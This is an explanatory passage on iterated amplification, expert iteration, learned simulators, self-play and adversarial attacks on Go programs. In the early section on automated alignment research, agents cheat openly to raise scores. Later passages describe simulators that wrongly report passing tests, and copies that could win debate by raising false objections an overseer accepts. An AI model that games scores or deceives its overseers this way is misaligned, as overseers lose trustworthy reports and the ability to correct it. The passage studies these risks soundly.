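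The agents' methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a benchmark hidden from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not carry over. Some of the benchmarks used a language model as judge, so these results are also some of the better evidence that judge models can help guide a search without the search merely exploiting them, when several imperfect measures are combined and one is kept secret.

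For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents' method closed 85 percent of the gap and the human ideas closed 20 percent, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison is biased towards the agents. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, which inflates it.

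TASTE tests a skill that comes earlier in research, choosing what to work on. Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals on a five-point scale, then selected 92 pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other. They estimate that another researcher would pick the same proposal 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time.

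All the other models, including Opus 4.8, scored within the range expected from guessing. In the other study, Opus 4.8 had found fixes for all ten faults. It could make steady progress when every attempt received a score, but it could not reliably pick which of two research plans an expert would prefer.

More thinking helped only Fable 5, which rose from 48 percent at its lowest effort setting to 60 at its highest. A written rubric helped it about as much. Baig and colleagues found that models often changed their estimates when the two proposals switched places, sometimes by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, although the rubric told them not to. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 reached 69 percent.

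With 92 pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the labels are opinions about proposals that no one has carried out. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Still, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were newer than Fable 5 and among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

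Studies in other fields support the same conclusion. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) measures how well models choose experiments on a fixed machine-learning problem, where each experiment returns a result. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same score. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compare models with a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the scientist's published ones, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts who didn't know the source rated AI proposals with no matching human paper as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers with no matching AI proposal.

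A score is not always reliable, either. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three sets of runs at the organisation Arcadia Impact. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheated openly, and the scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. The researchers also formed mistaken impressions of what had happened from reading the agents' long logs.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that this kind of error could be disastrous even if no AI system is trying to deceive anyone. If agents do safety research that people can't evaluate well, their mistakes may add up to a convincing but false case that a dangerous system is safe. Iterated amplification would face the same risk when H combines answers that H cannot check.

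### What Deep Cogito has disclosed

The company Deep Cogito says it already trains language models by iterated distillation and amplification. Its *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) announced five open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, built on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. A footnote gives written reasoning, checking answers and sampling several responses as examples of the company's amplification methods.

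Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to models with up to 671 billion parameters and compared it with AlphaGo, which it describes as retraining its network on the visit counts of its search. That description fits AlphaGo Zero, not the original AlphaGo. For three of the four new models, training mainly aimed to improve answers given without written reasoning. For the largest, training also rewarded the reasoning itself, not only the final answer. The company reports that this model matches DeepSeek's R1 with reasoning 60 percent shorter, and that training all eight of its models cost less than $3.5 million in total. According to VentureBeat's *Deep Cogito goes big releasing 4 new open source hybrid reasoning models*, the model runs chains of reasoning during training, then trains on its own intermediate thoughts.

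Neither announcement gives the algorithm, the number of rounds or a comparison with the same models trained without the loop. The models' scores may come from the loop, the data or the strong models they started from. Deep Cogito also says it uses the method in all domains, including those where answers can't be verified, but it doesn't say how it decides which answers are better in those domains.

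Deep Cogito calls its method an alignment strategy that is not limited by the overseer's intelligence. In Christiano's proposal, the goal comes from a human overseer's judgment. Deep Cogito describes no such overseer, and its published results measure ability, not whether the models keep anyone's aims from one round to the next.

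## What a simulator contributes

The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game and which position follows each move. The rules for moves make it possible to build a simulator, which gives the consequences of an action without anyone taking it in the world. A search can use the simulator to try a move, examine what follows, then go back and try another. A win condition only grades the outcome, and a task can have a win condition or a simulator without having both.

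### What exact rules provide

According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), AlphaZero's search uses the rules in three places. The rules give the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and identify positions where the game is over. At those final positions, the simulator also applies the win condition to give the result.

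A program that has the exact rules of a game needs only computation to look ahead. At 1,600 simulations per move, AlphaGo Zero tries up to 320,000 continuations in a game of 200 moves. A disastrous sacrifice tried during the search leaves the real game unchanged. The program can also play as many full games as its hardware allows, and it finished about 19 per second in its three-day run.

The predicted positions are also always right, although AlphaZero may misjudge who is winning in them. If a program instead had to guess each next position from experience and was right 99 percent of the time, its predicted position would be correct about 82 percent of the time 20 moves ahead and 61 percent of the time 50 moves ahead.

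The rules of Go determine everything that can happen on the board, so they already imply the best move in every position, and finding it only takes computation. A program can therefore discover new facts about Go without outside information. It can't discover how a new drug affects patients this way, because no one has a set of rules that implies the answer.

### Four kinds of task

| | A clear result | No agreed result |
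|---|---|---|
| **Simulator** | Go, formal proof | An essay |
| **No simulator** | A clinical trial | Designing a transit system |

Formal proof, like Go, has a simulator. A search can use the proof checker Lean to find what would remain to be proved after each step and to determine when the proof is complete.

A clinical trial has a measurable result, such as the share of patients alive after five years. But a doctor can't give a patient the drug, note the outcome, then go back in time and give the same patient a placebo. The trial has to compare two groups of people, which takes years and puts some of them at risk, so a search couldn't run 1,600 trials to choose one treatment.

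An essay's next state is easy to produce, since adding a sentence gives a new draft and deleting it restores the old one, but no rule determines which draft is better. This classification depends on the essay's purpose. If the writer wants to change readers' minds, the essay belongs in the same category as the clinical trial, because a survey can measure the result but the simulator would have to predict how readers would respond as well as how the text changes.

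Planners do have traffic models, but these give estimates, and checking them takes a long time. Christiano and colleagues consider training an AI to predict how transit systems turn out in the long run, and note that each new data point would arrive with a ten-year delay. Even with a perfect forecast, if one design carries more passengers and the other serves poorer districts better, someone still has to decide which matters more.

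AlphaZero's method can fail even with a simulator and a clear result. DeepSeek's failed attempt to use it on mathematics had both. The next state was the old text with the new words added, and an answer key determined the result.

### A program that learns its own simulator

DeepMind's MuZero runs a search like AlphaZero's without using the rules inside it. In their place it has a learned model, which Schrittwieser and colleagues build from three functions:

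- The representation function h turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or the last 32 screens of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state, s⁰.
- The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the expected reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
- The prediction function f takes a hidden state and returns a probability for each action and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

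To assess a cut in the centre of a Go board, MuZero encodes the current position with h, applies g to the hidden state and the cut, and evaluates the new hidden state with f. It never computes the board position after the cut.

Training starts from a position in a real game. The program encodes that position, feeds g the next five actions that it really took, and compares its predictions with what happened. The loss is

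l = Σₖ [l_r(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + l_v(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + l_p(π_{t+k}, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²

where k runs from 0 to 5. Here u is the reward that the game paid and π is the search's visit shares. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari video games, which can last half an hour, z adds up the rewards from the next few steps and the search's estimate of the rest. The last term penalises large weights, as in AlphaGo Zero.

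No part of this loss compares the hidden state with the real board or screen, so the model can leave out details that don't help it predict rewards, values or moves. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) describes training MuZero to predict the observations too. The model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero behaved in much the same way.

In Go, MuZero became slightly stronger than AlphaZero while using less computation per position, and it matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi. Wu and colleagues found that the better method may depend on the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on 57 Atari games, where its median score was 2,041 percent on a scale that puts human testers at 100. The best earlier program had reached 1,921 percent, and MuZero beat it in 42 of the games.

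MuZero still depends on real games and real rewards. A program containing the rules supplies the legal moves in the current position, carries out the chosen move and scores the finished game. For Atari, MuZero used 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of play at normal speed. A variant that reanalyzed earlier play with its latest network to get better training targets used only 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days. Its median human-normalized score was 731 percent, compared with 431 percent for the best earlier method given the same amount of play.

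A program with a learned model can therefore learn more from each real game, but it still needs to play them. MuZero shows that a search doesn't need a perfect simulator if the program can act in the real environment, fail and start again many times, which isn't possible in medicine or transit planning.

### Why planners find the errors

MuZero's model worked much better for long searches in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero played about as well as AlphaZero, which had a perfect simulator, even when searching for ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, scores improved with longer searches up to about 100 simulations, then levelled off and fell slightly. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the Atari model was less accurate.

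*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) measured such errors directly. The researchers trained 80 MuZero agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then fed sequences of actions into each learned model and compared the total reward it predicted with the total the real task would have given.

Predictions one or two steps ahead were very accurate, but the errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for actions the agent would normally take. They were larger for sequences it would rarely choose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the policies the same agent reached later. This limits planning, because a search can't select a better policy if the model gives that policy a low value.

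Jinke He and colleagues then tested how well the learned models supported search. They removed the network's move probabilities, which normally guide MuZero's search, and replaced its evaluations with random play inside the learned model. This unguided search worked to some extent on the pole task, though much worse than the same search with the true simulator, and it failed completely on the other two tasks. When they restored the move probabilities, planning improved on the network's own choices in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but less than it did with the true simulator, and it gave no improvement in Breakout.

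A planner makes model errors worse because it picks the plan with the highest estimated value, and a plan can rank highest because the model overrates it. Suppose a planner compares 50 familiar plans, each really worth 10, with 50 unfamiliar ones, each really worth 8. The model's estimates have independent random errors, typically about 0.1 for the familiar plans and 2 for the unfamiliar ones. The highest estimate will be around 10.2 among the familiar plans and 12.5 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan, which is really worth 8. With 1,000 plans of each kind, the highest estimate will rise to about 14.5, but the chosen plan will still be worth 8.

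A planner that picks the plan an imperfect model rates highest tends to pick one the model overrates, even though no one designed the planner to look for mistakes and the model isn't biased in favour of unfamiliar plans. A more thorough search widens the gap between the plan's predicted and actual results, whereas with the exact rules of Go it approaches perfect play.

MuZero's move probabilities partly protect it from errors in its learned model. They direct the search towards actions the program often takes, for which the model has the most training data. On the pole task, He et al. found smaller prediction errors when these probabilities guided the search than when every action started with equal probability. The probabilities mainly save computation in AlphaZero, but in MuZero they also keep the search where the model is reliable. This makes it harder for MuZero to find a good plan that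 is very different from what it already does.

Real play also corrects some of a program's mistakes. The program acts on plans it overrates, so its next games reveal those mistakes and training can fix them. It may not try plans it underrates, so it still needs to explore. A failed attempt in a video game uses a few minutes of computer time, but a planner that overrates a bridge design can't learn from failure with so little loss.

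### Simulators for agents that use computers

Software is one of the few practical fields that already have nearly exact simulators. A virtual machine behaves like a real computer, and its user can save its state, run a risky command and then restore the saved state. But it doesn't reproduce everything an agent might deal with, such as a company's private systems or a customer's account. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) recommends learned simulators for training such agents, because practice on real systems raises safety and privacy problems and some actions can't be undone.

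Researchers have used language models for this purpose since at least 2024. *R-WoM* (2025) credits WebDreamer with the first version, in which one language model predicts the result of each action on a website and a judge model scores the predicted results. WebDreamer thus replaces both the simulator and the win condition with model estimates. Later systems improve the simulator and the agent together.

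The most ambitious of these simulators is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026). It covers seven settings, including command lines, web searches and Android phones, and learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real systems. The simulator receives a description of the starting state, the history so far and the agent's next action, then writes what the agent would see. For example, if the agent runs a script that needs too much memory, the simulator may return the error message a real computer would produce.

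Such a simulator can also create difficulties on request. In one of the Qwen Team's examples, the instructions describe a computer with 2 gigabytes of free disk space, where a large software package must download normally and then fail to unpack. Another simulation can return incomplete search results, so the agent has to keep looking. Real systems produce these situations only occasionally, and an agent may need to encounter many of them to learn how to respond.

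Training with controlled simulations substantially raised agents' scores on MCPMark, a test of using software tools, and on WideSearch, a test of broad web research. Neither test is part of the simulation, so at least some of what the agents learned carried over to tasks outside it. The Qwen Team also found that training with simulation improved agents more than training in real environments alone. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) reports consistent gains from a similar method, both when agents trained only on synthetic experience and when they trained first in simulation and then in real environments.

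Agents can learn more from these imperfect simulators than from the real environments they copy, probably because the simulators offer a greater variety of tasks and can match the difficulty to the agent. Training on a situation that never occurred can help an agent, provided the right response to it is also right in reality.

The simulators can still produce wrong results. *False Prophets* (2026) describes them as less reliable than virtual machines, though much more flexible. If using a certain command made a simulated computer wrongly report that every test had passed, training would reinforce that command. The agent would then fail on a real computer, and its developers would find out only if they tested it on one.

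Simulators also can't supply missing facts. If an agent in a simulated web search asks for yesterday's election result, the simulator can write a convincing news page, but it has to invent the winner unless its instructions include the result. The agent may learn how to compare news sources from such pages, but not who actually won the election.

### Asking copies and observing the world

The overseer H in iterated amplification is in a similar position. To find out what would happen if the city closed a bus route, H asks a copy of the model A. The copy answers from its training, which all other copies of A share. H can compare their answers, look for contradictions and combine facts that no copy had put together. These steps use only what H already knows and what A learned in training, and they add no new observations.

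Rearranging existing knowledge can still produce new knowledge. Suppose one copy recalls that a drug blocks an enzyme, and another recalls that this enzyme removes a second drug from the blood. H can conclude, without any new observations, that patients who take both may end up with too much of the second drug. But these two facts don't determine how many patients would be harmed, and asking a thousand more copies would only give H more estimates based on the same knowledge.

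In the 2018 puzzle experiments, true information entered the training targets through H's lookups of single facts, which Christiano and colleagues call "primitive questions". Without these lookups, A would still have received the puzzle's facts as input, but its training targets would have come from its own random answers, unconnected to those facts.

A human overseer can have something similar to a simulator. Christiano's proposal does not prevent H from searching records, ordering a survey or running an experiment, and the 2016 version lets the person use any available tools. How much H needs these resources depends on the question, as the transit system example shows.

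| Question about the transit system | What H needs to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does the timetable require more trains than the budget pays for? | Reasoning from the plan |
| What did similar lines cost to build? | Records of past projects |
| How many drivers would switch to the new line? | A survey or trial service, and finally the line itself |
| Is a shorter journey worth a longer walk to the station? | A value judgment |

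In mathematics, program analysis and checking a plan for contradictions, the answer already follows from the information H has, and more thought can uncover it. For these problems, repeated amplification therefore has something comparable to the rules of Go. Predictions about how people, materials or organisms will respond to something new usually need an experiment. H can narrow the range of likely answers by reasoning, but can't determine by reasoning alone which of two predictions is true if both fit everything known so far.

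Amplification can still help H decide what to observe. Suppose H's analysis favours a railway if more than 40,000 people a day would use the line and a bus route if fewer would, and no other uncertainty would change the choice. A survey of likely passengers would then be much more useful than another study of construction costs. The copies of A can work this out without new data by checking how each unknown would affect the choice.

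H also has to be careful when using A's forecasts to choose among many designs. If A has learned mostly about ordinary bus and rail lines, its largest errors will probably be on unusual designs, and the design with the best forecast may be one that A badly overrates. H could stay close to systems that cities have already built, as MuZero's search stays close to familiar moves, but would then miss any better design that differs greatly from them. A small trial of an unusual design would reveal some of the errors, but each result would take months.

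## What self-play contributes

The rules of Go determine the position after each move, but not which reply the opponent will choose. In training, AlphaGo Zero played against a copy of itself, which supplied the replies and was always as strong as the player it faced.

### Expert iteration without an opponent

The best-known examples of expert iteration also use self-play, but Christiano has called the two "orthogonal", meaning that a system can have either without the other. His example is MuZero, which runs the same loop of search and training on single-player games. In his view, AlphaGo Zero and the early Hex program just happened to play board games. He also rejected a description of iterated amplification as a safe version of self-play, because he wants amplification to compete with deep learning in general.

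Self-play can also work without search. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model by having it play simple games against itself, then making the moves that led to wins more likely.

| | A copy is the opponent | No opponent |
|---|---|---|
| **Learns from a search** | AlphaGo Zero, the Hex program | MuZero on Atari, AlphaProof |
| **Learns without a search** | SPIRAL | DeepSeek's R1-Zero |

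### An opponent that keeps pace

A beginner who wins one of 1,000 games against a champion learns little about which moves were good, because nearly every game ends the same way. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half its games, so it can compare what it did in the wins and the losses. The copy also improves whenever the program does. Liu and colleagues found that their models kept improving in self-play, whereas training against a fixed opponent failed. A model that always faces the same opponent may learn only tricks that beat that opponent.

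A Go program that plays against itself faces a stronger opponent as it improves. Tasks without an opponent don't get harder in this way, so Polu and colleagues had to supply theorems at several levels of difficulty.

Self-play can also correct a program's weaknesses. If a program tends to leave a group of stones undefended, its copy may happen to capture the group and win. Training makes the capture more likely in later games, so the program loses more games because of the habit until training removes it. But this works only if a copy first finds the capture.

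*A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "self-play" more broadly, for any method in which a learner improves by playing against a changing set of opponents. These opponents may include older versions of the learner or different programs, which may expose weaknesses that the latest copy does not.

### A guarantee against every opponent

In a two-player zero-sum game, such as a penalty kick in football, one player's gain is the other's loss. The kicker aims left or right, and the goalkeeper dives left or right at the same moment. The table gives invented chances of a goal, with left and right as the kicker sees them.

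| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims left | 50% | 90% |
| Kicker aims right | 90% | 30% |

A kicker who always aims left scores only 50 percent of the time once the keeper notices, and one who always aims right scores 30 percent. A kicker who aims left with probability p, and otherwise right, has a worst-case scoring rate of

min[50p + 90(1 − p), 90p + 30(1 − p)] percent,

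where the two expressions are the rates against a keeper who dives left and one who dives right. The minimum is highest at p = 0.6, where both rates are 66 percent.

The kicker's minimax policy, the one with the best worst case, is to aim left 60 percent of the time. The kicker then scores 66 percent of the time whatever the keeper does. The keeper's minimax policy is to dive left 60 percent of the time, which limits the kicker to 66 percent under any policy. Neither player can do better by changing only their own policy, so the two policies form a Nash equilibrium.

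A policy's exploitability is how far its worst case falls short of this guaranteed value. A kicker who aims left 70 percent of the time scores 62 percent against a keeper who always dives left, so that policy's exploitability is four percentage points.

A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but Drabent, in *Beyond Zero-Sum*, notes that they all have the same value and that their policies are interchangeable. A program therefore needs to find only one equilibrium, and it keeps its guaranteed value against an opponent trained to a different one. MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, writes that the usual drawback of self-play is that later opponents may behave very differently from the learner's own copies. In two-player zero-sum games, such opponents can't reduce the guaranteed value of a learner that has reached an equilibrium.

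Self-play doesn't always reach an equilibrium. If each player in a penalty kick responds only to the other's last choice, the keeper dives left, the kicker switches to the right, the keeper follows, the kicker switches back, and the cycle never ends. If each responds to the average of the other's past choices instead, those averages approach the 60–40 equilibrium mix. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium, but there is no such proof for a neural network with limited training.

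The minimax policy is also cautious. Against a keeper who always dives right, it scores only 66 percent, while aiming left every time would score 90. Noam Brown, who built the first superhuman programs for no-limit poker before joining OpenAI, told Latent Space that the same trade-off applies to those programs, which beat everyone but may win less money from a weak player than a human expert would.

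### A convention that others don't share

This kind of guarantee is much less useful when players need to cooperate. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road. Each scores 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they collide.

| | Other driver keeps left | Other driver keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 1 | 0 |
| Keep right | 0 | 1 |

In one training run, 55 percent of the copies happen to keep left at the start. Keeping left then scores 0.55 on average and keeping right scores 0.45, so training makes keeping left more common until every copy does it and scores 1. In another run, more copies happen to start on the right, so all of them learn to keep right and also score 1. If a driver from one run meets a driver from the other, both score 0.

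Both runs reached a Nash equilibrium, but these equilibria are not interchangeable, and a perfect score in self-play does not show which side people drive on. Choosing a side at random is the minimax policy here and guarantees an average of 0.5 against anyone, but it would be dangerous on a real road.

Brown told Latent Space that self-play in two-player zero-sum games converges to the minimax policy, which is usually what the developers want. Brown added that outside such games is "where the AlphaGo analogy breaks down", but then softened this to say that self-play would be harder there than it was for AlphaGo. In a game with room for cooperation, a player has to adapt to the others, as someone at a table of French speakers should switch to French. According to *Lecture 06* (2025), notes on a talk Brown gave at Berkeley, people's intuitions about self-play are overfit to games like Go and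 chess.

Turning a task into a zero-sum game doesn't solve the problem if the game rewards the wrong thing. In Brown's example, one model generates mathematics problems and another tries to solve them. The first could win by generating 30-digit multiplications, which are hard for the solver but teach it little of interest.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven powers compete for control of Europe. All players give their orders at the same time, and an attack often needs support from another player's unit, whose order must match the attack exactly. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk to each other, so they have to guess what a potential ally will do.

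In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained a program called DORA to play Diplomacy through self-play, with no human data. DORA searches one turn ahead for an approximate equilibrium, and its network learns to propose the moves that the search picks, so the method resembles expert iteration.

DORA was first tested on a zero-sum, two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria. It played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it as much as they liked beforehand. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and scored 73 percent as France, the harder side. After a correction for luck, its overall score was 78 percent.

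Bakhtin and colleagues put one copy of a program among six copies of another for the seven-player game. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. They trained the "human-started" program by self-play, starting from networks that had learned from human games. If all seven players did equally well, each would score 14.3 percent.

| Single player | Six opponents | Single player's score |
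|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started program | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started program | DORA | 3.2% |

The two DORA runs used the same method and differed only in their random numbers, yet each did badly when playing among copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as evidence that the runs reached different equilibria. The program initialized from human play did far better among SearchBots than DORA did, probably because its self-play started from conventions that SearchBot shares.

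The opponents in the seven-player games were programs trained on human games, so the evidence about playing with people is indirect. A follow-up paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), also reports that DORA plays poorly with anyone but itself. The paper's method keeps self-play close to human play with a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from one trained to imitate people.

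Having more than two players doesn't always cause this problem. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that self-play had already produced superhuman programs for six-player poker. Poker leaves little room for alliances, so players depend much less on shared conventions.

### Negotiating with copies and with people

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tested a task that can be made cooperative or competitive. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls after discussing them in ordinary language. Each player privately values the items differently, and both get nothing if their final proposals don't match. If the players' items are worth X and Y to them, the first player's reward is

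R = X + λY,

and the second player's is Y + λX. With λ = 1 the game is fully cooperative, with λ = 0 each player cares only about their own items, and with λ = −1 it is zero-sum.

Liao and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play 500 games against itself in each round, then trained it on the conversations that earned above-average rewards. They ran up to ten rounds and tested the models with 60 paid human players.

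| | Before, with a copy | Best, with a copy | Before, with people | Best, with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own items only (λ = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative (λ = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

The model's scores rose 14- to 17-fold in games with a copy of itself and 2.5- to 6-fold in games with people, so most of what it learned carried over. But it mainly learned to finish the game, which makes the gains weaker evidence for self-play in cooperative tasks than they appear. With λ = 0, it reached a valid agreement with its copy in 6.8 percent of games before training and 96.4 percent after. Dividing the average score by the agreement rate gives about six points per agreement in both cases. In games with people that ended in agreement, scores didn't rise with further rounds of training. Liao and colleagues attribute the gains to the model following the rules and inventing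 fewer items, not to better negotiating.

Unlike the drivers, the model had learned from human text, so it started out with English and many human conventions. Ten rounds may also have been too few to move it far from them. Liao and colleagues suggest both explanations. They also cite earlier work in which agents trained by self-play invented ways of communicating that people couldn't understand. In the cooperative game, scores with people peaked and began to fall before the tenth round.

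The zero-sum version, where the theory is strongest, gave the worst results. The models got better at reaching agreements with copies of themselves but routinely failed to reach them with people, and they didn't improve against GPT-4. A zero-sum player can always score 0 by refusing every deal, so the minimax guarantee offers little here. In practice, whether a game is zero-sum matters less than whether playing it well requires the skill the developers want.

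### From simple games to mathematics

SPIRAL tests whether competition can teach something useful outside the game. Liu and colleagues trained language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified version with three cards) and a simple negotiation game. They then tested the models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics and science, that were not used in training.

One model plays both sides, and the sides may not be equally easy. The training therefore compares each result with the usual result for that role:

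A = R − b,

where R is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and b is a running average of R for that game and role. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages 0.4, a win counts as +0.6 and a loss as −1.4. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out any reasoning after about 200 training steps.

| Training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average score on the eight tests |
|---|---|
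| None | 34.0% |
| Imitating 25,000 games by a larger model | 39.7% |
| Self-play on Kuhn poker only | 43.4% |
| Self-play on all three games | 44.5% |

An 8-billion-parameter model from the same family gained about as much, rising from 39.5 to 49.6 percent. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, gained only 2 points.

Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values. That may explain part of the improvement, but three-card poker alone produced nearly all of it, and the game contains very little mathematics. The training may mostly have made the model use abilities it already had, as Yue and colleagues found for training with answer keys. A model that DeepSeek had already trained to reason also improved, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from learning to write out an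 argument.

Either way, the result shows that a game can supply a useful training signal for a different task. But the guarantee that a minimax policy can't lose at Kuhn poker on average doesn't extend to algebra, because the game doesn't penalise algebra mistakes.

### Superhuman programs that lose to weak ones

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, the setting where self-play is most likely to work. Yet researchers found a serious weakness in KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does.

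Wang and colleagues trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search. After a simple rule was added to KataGo, this adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a second adversary against the patched version, which exploited a deeper fault, a kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges.

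| KataGo's simulations per move | Games won by the second adversary |
|---|---|
| No search (patched) | 100% |
| 4,096 (patched) | 95.7% |
| 4,096 (unpatched) | 97.3% |
| 1 million (unpatched) | 82% |
| 10 million (unpatched) | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Running 10 million takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helps, but it relies on the same network that misjudges the position. In a typical loss, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game.

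Human amateurs can beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo, a program that beats professionals. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. A Go expert on the team learned its method from its games and used it to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

KataGo's developer then added examples of the dangerous positions to a small share of its training games. This worked well against the original adversary, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new ones. They also tried two other defences. One alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced the usual type of network with a transformer, in case the usual type caused the weakness.

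| Defended program | Simulations per move | Games won by a new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo with added positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo with added positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 65 percent of games against the December version won only 27 percent when that version used 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The adversary that won 81 percent of games against the program with nine rounds of defence won only 4 percent when the program searched eight times as much. But none of the defences held against every new adversary, and most of the adversaries that succeeded exploited variants of the same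 fault. People find these variants about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn to handle them almost one by one.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the fault. A program that plays only opponents that match its strength and choose moves the same way has little incentive to explore positions that neither side rates as important. They haven't proved this, since the transformer experiment rules out only one other explanation and the fault could come from deep learning more generally.

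Self-play can leave such a fault in place because the program rarely reaches the positions that expose it. Suppose a position that KataGo misjudges comes up in one self-play game in 100,000. The fault then affects at most one result in 100,000, which is too rare to change the program's rating or training much. But an opponent that steers towards that position in every game can win almost every time. A self-play rating measures how well a program does in the positions its own copies reach, while exploitability depends on its worst result against any opponent.

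DORA had a similar gap. It beat top human players in the two-player game, but a program trained only to exploit it won 90.5 percent of their games. Both groups of Go researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents, which may find more of these faults but takes more computation.

### Copies that cooperate

In iterated amplification, all the copies of A are supposed to help H answer a question. Suppose one copy estimates that closing a bus route would affect 400 people a day, when the true number is 4,000. No other copy gains anything by exposing the mistake. In self-play, a copy that exploited a mistake this large would probably win the game, and training would make it more likely to exploit similar mistakes.

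H can ask a second copy to check the estimate, but that copy may well make the same mistake. KataGo's copies also shared a fault, and it survived training equivalent to over 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, even though self-play rewarded each copy for exploiting the other's faults. Copies that only cooperate have less incentive to find a shared fault.

The driving problem can also arise among helpers. The copies might start using "a busy route" to mean one that is full on weekday mornings, while H uses it to mean one that is busy all week. They would understand one another, but H would misread their answers. A human who regularly writes the questions and reads the replies can keep the copies close to ordinary usage, much as the penalty in Diplomacy keeps a program close to human play. This protection weakens if a trained stand-in does most of H's work, as one did in the 2018 puzzle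 experiments.

A designer could bring competition back by rewarding one copy for finding mistakes in another's answer. This would be a zero-sum game with H as the referee, so the minimax policy would be the one best at convincing H. A Go program can trick its opponent into a blunder, but the rules still determine who won. Here H determines the winner, so a copy could win by raising a false objection that H accepts.
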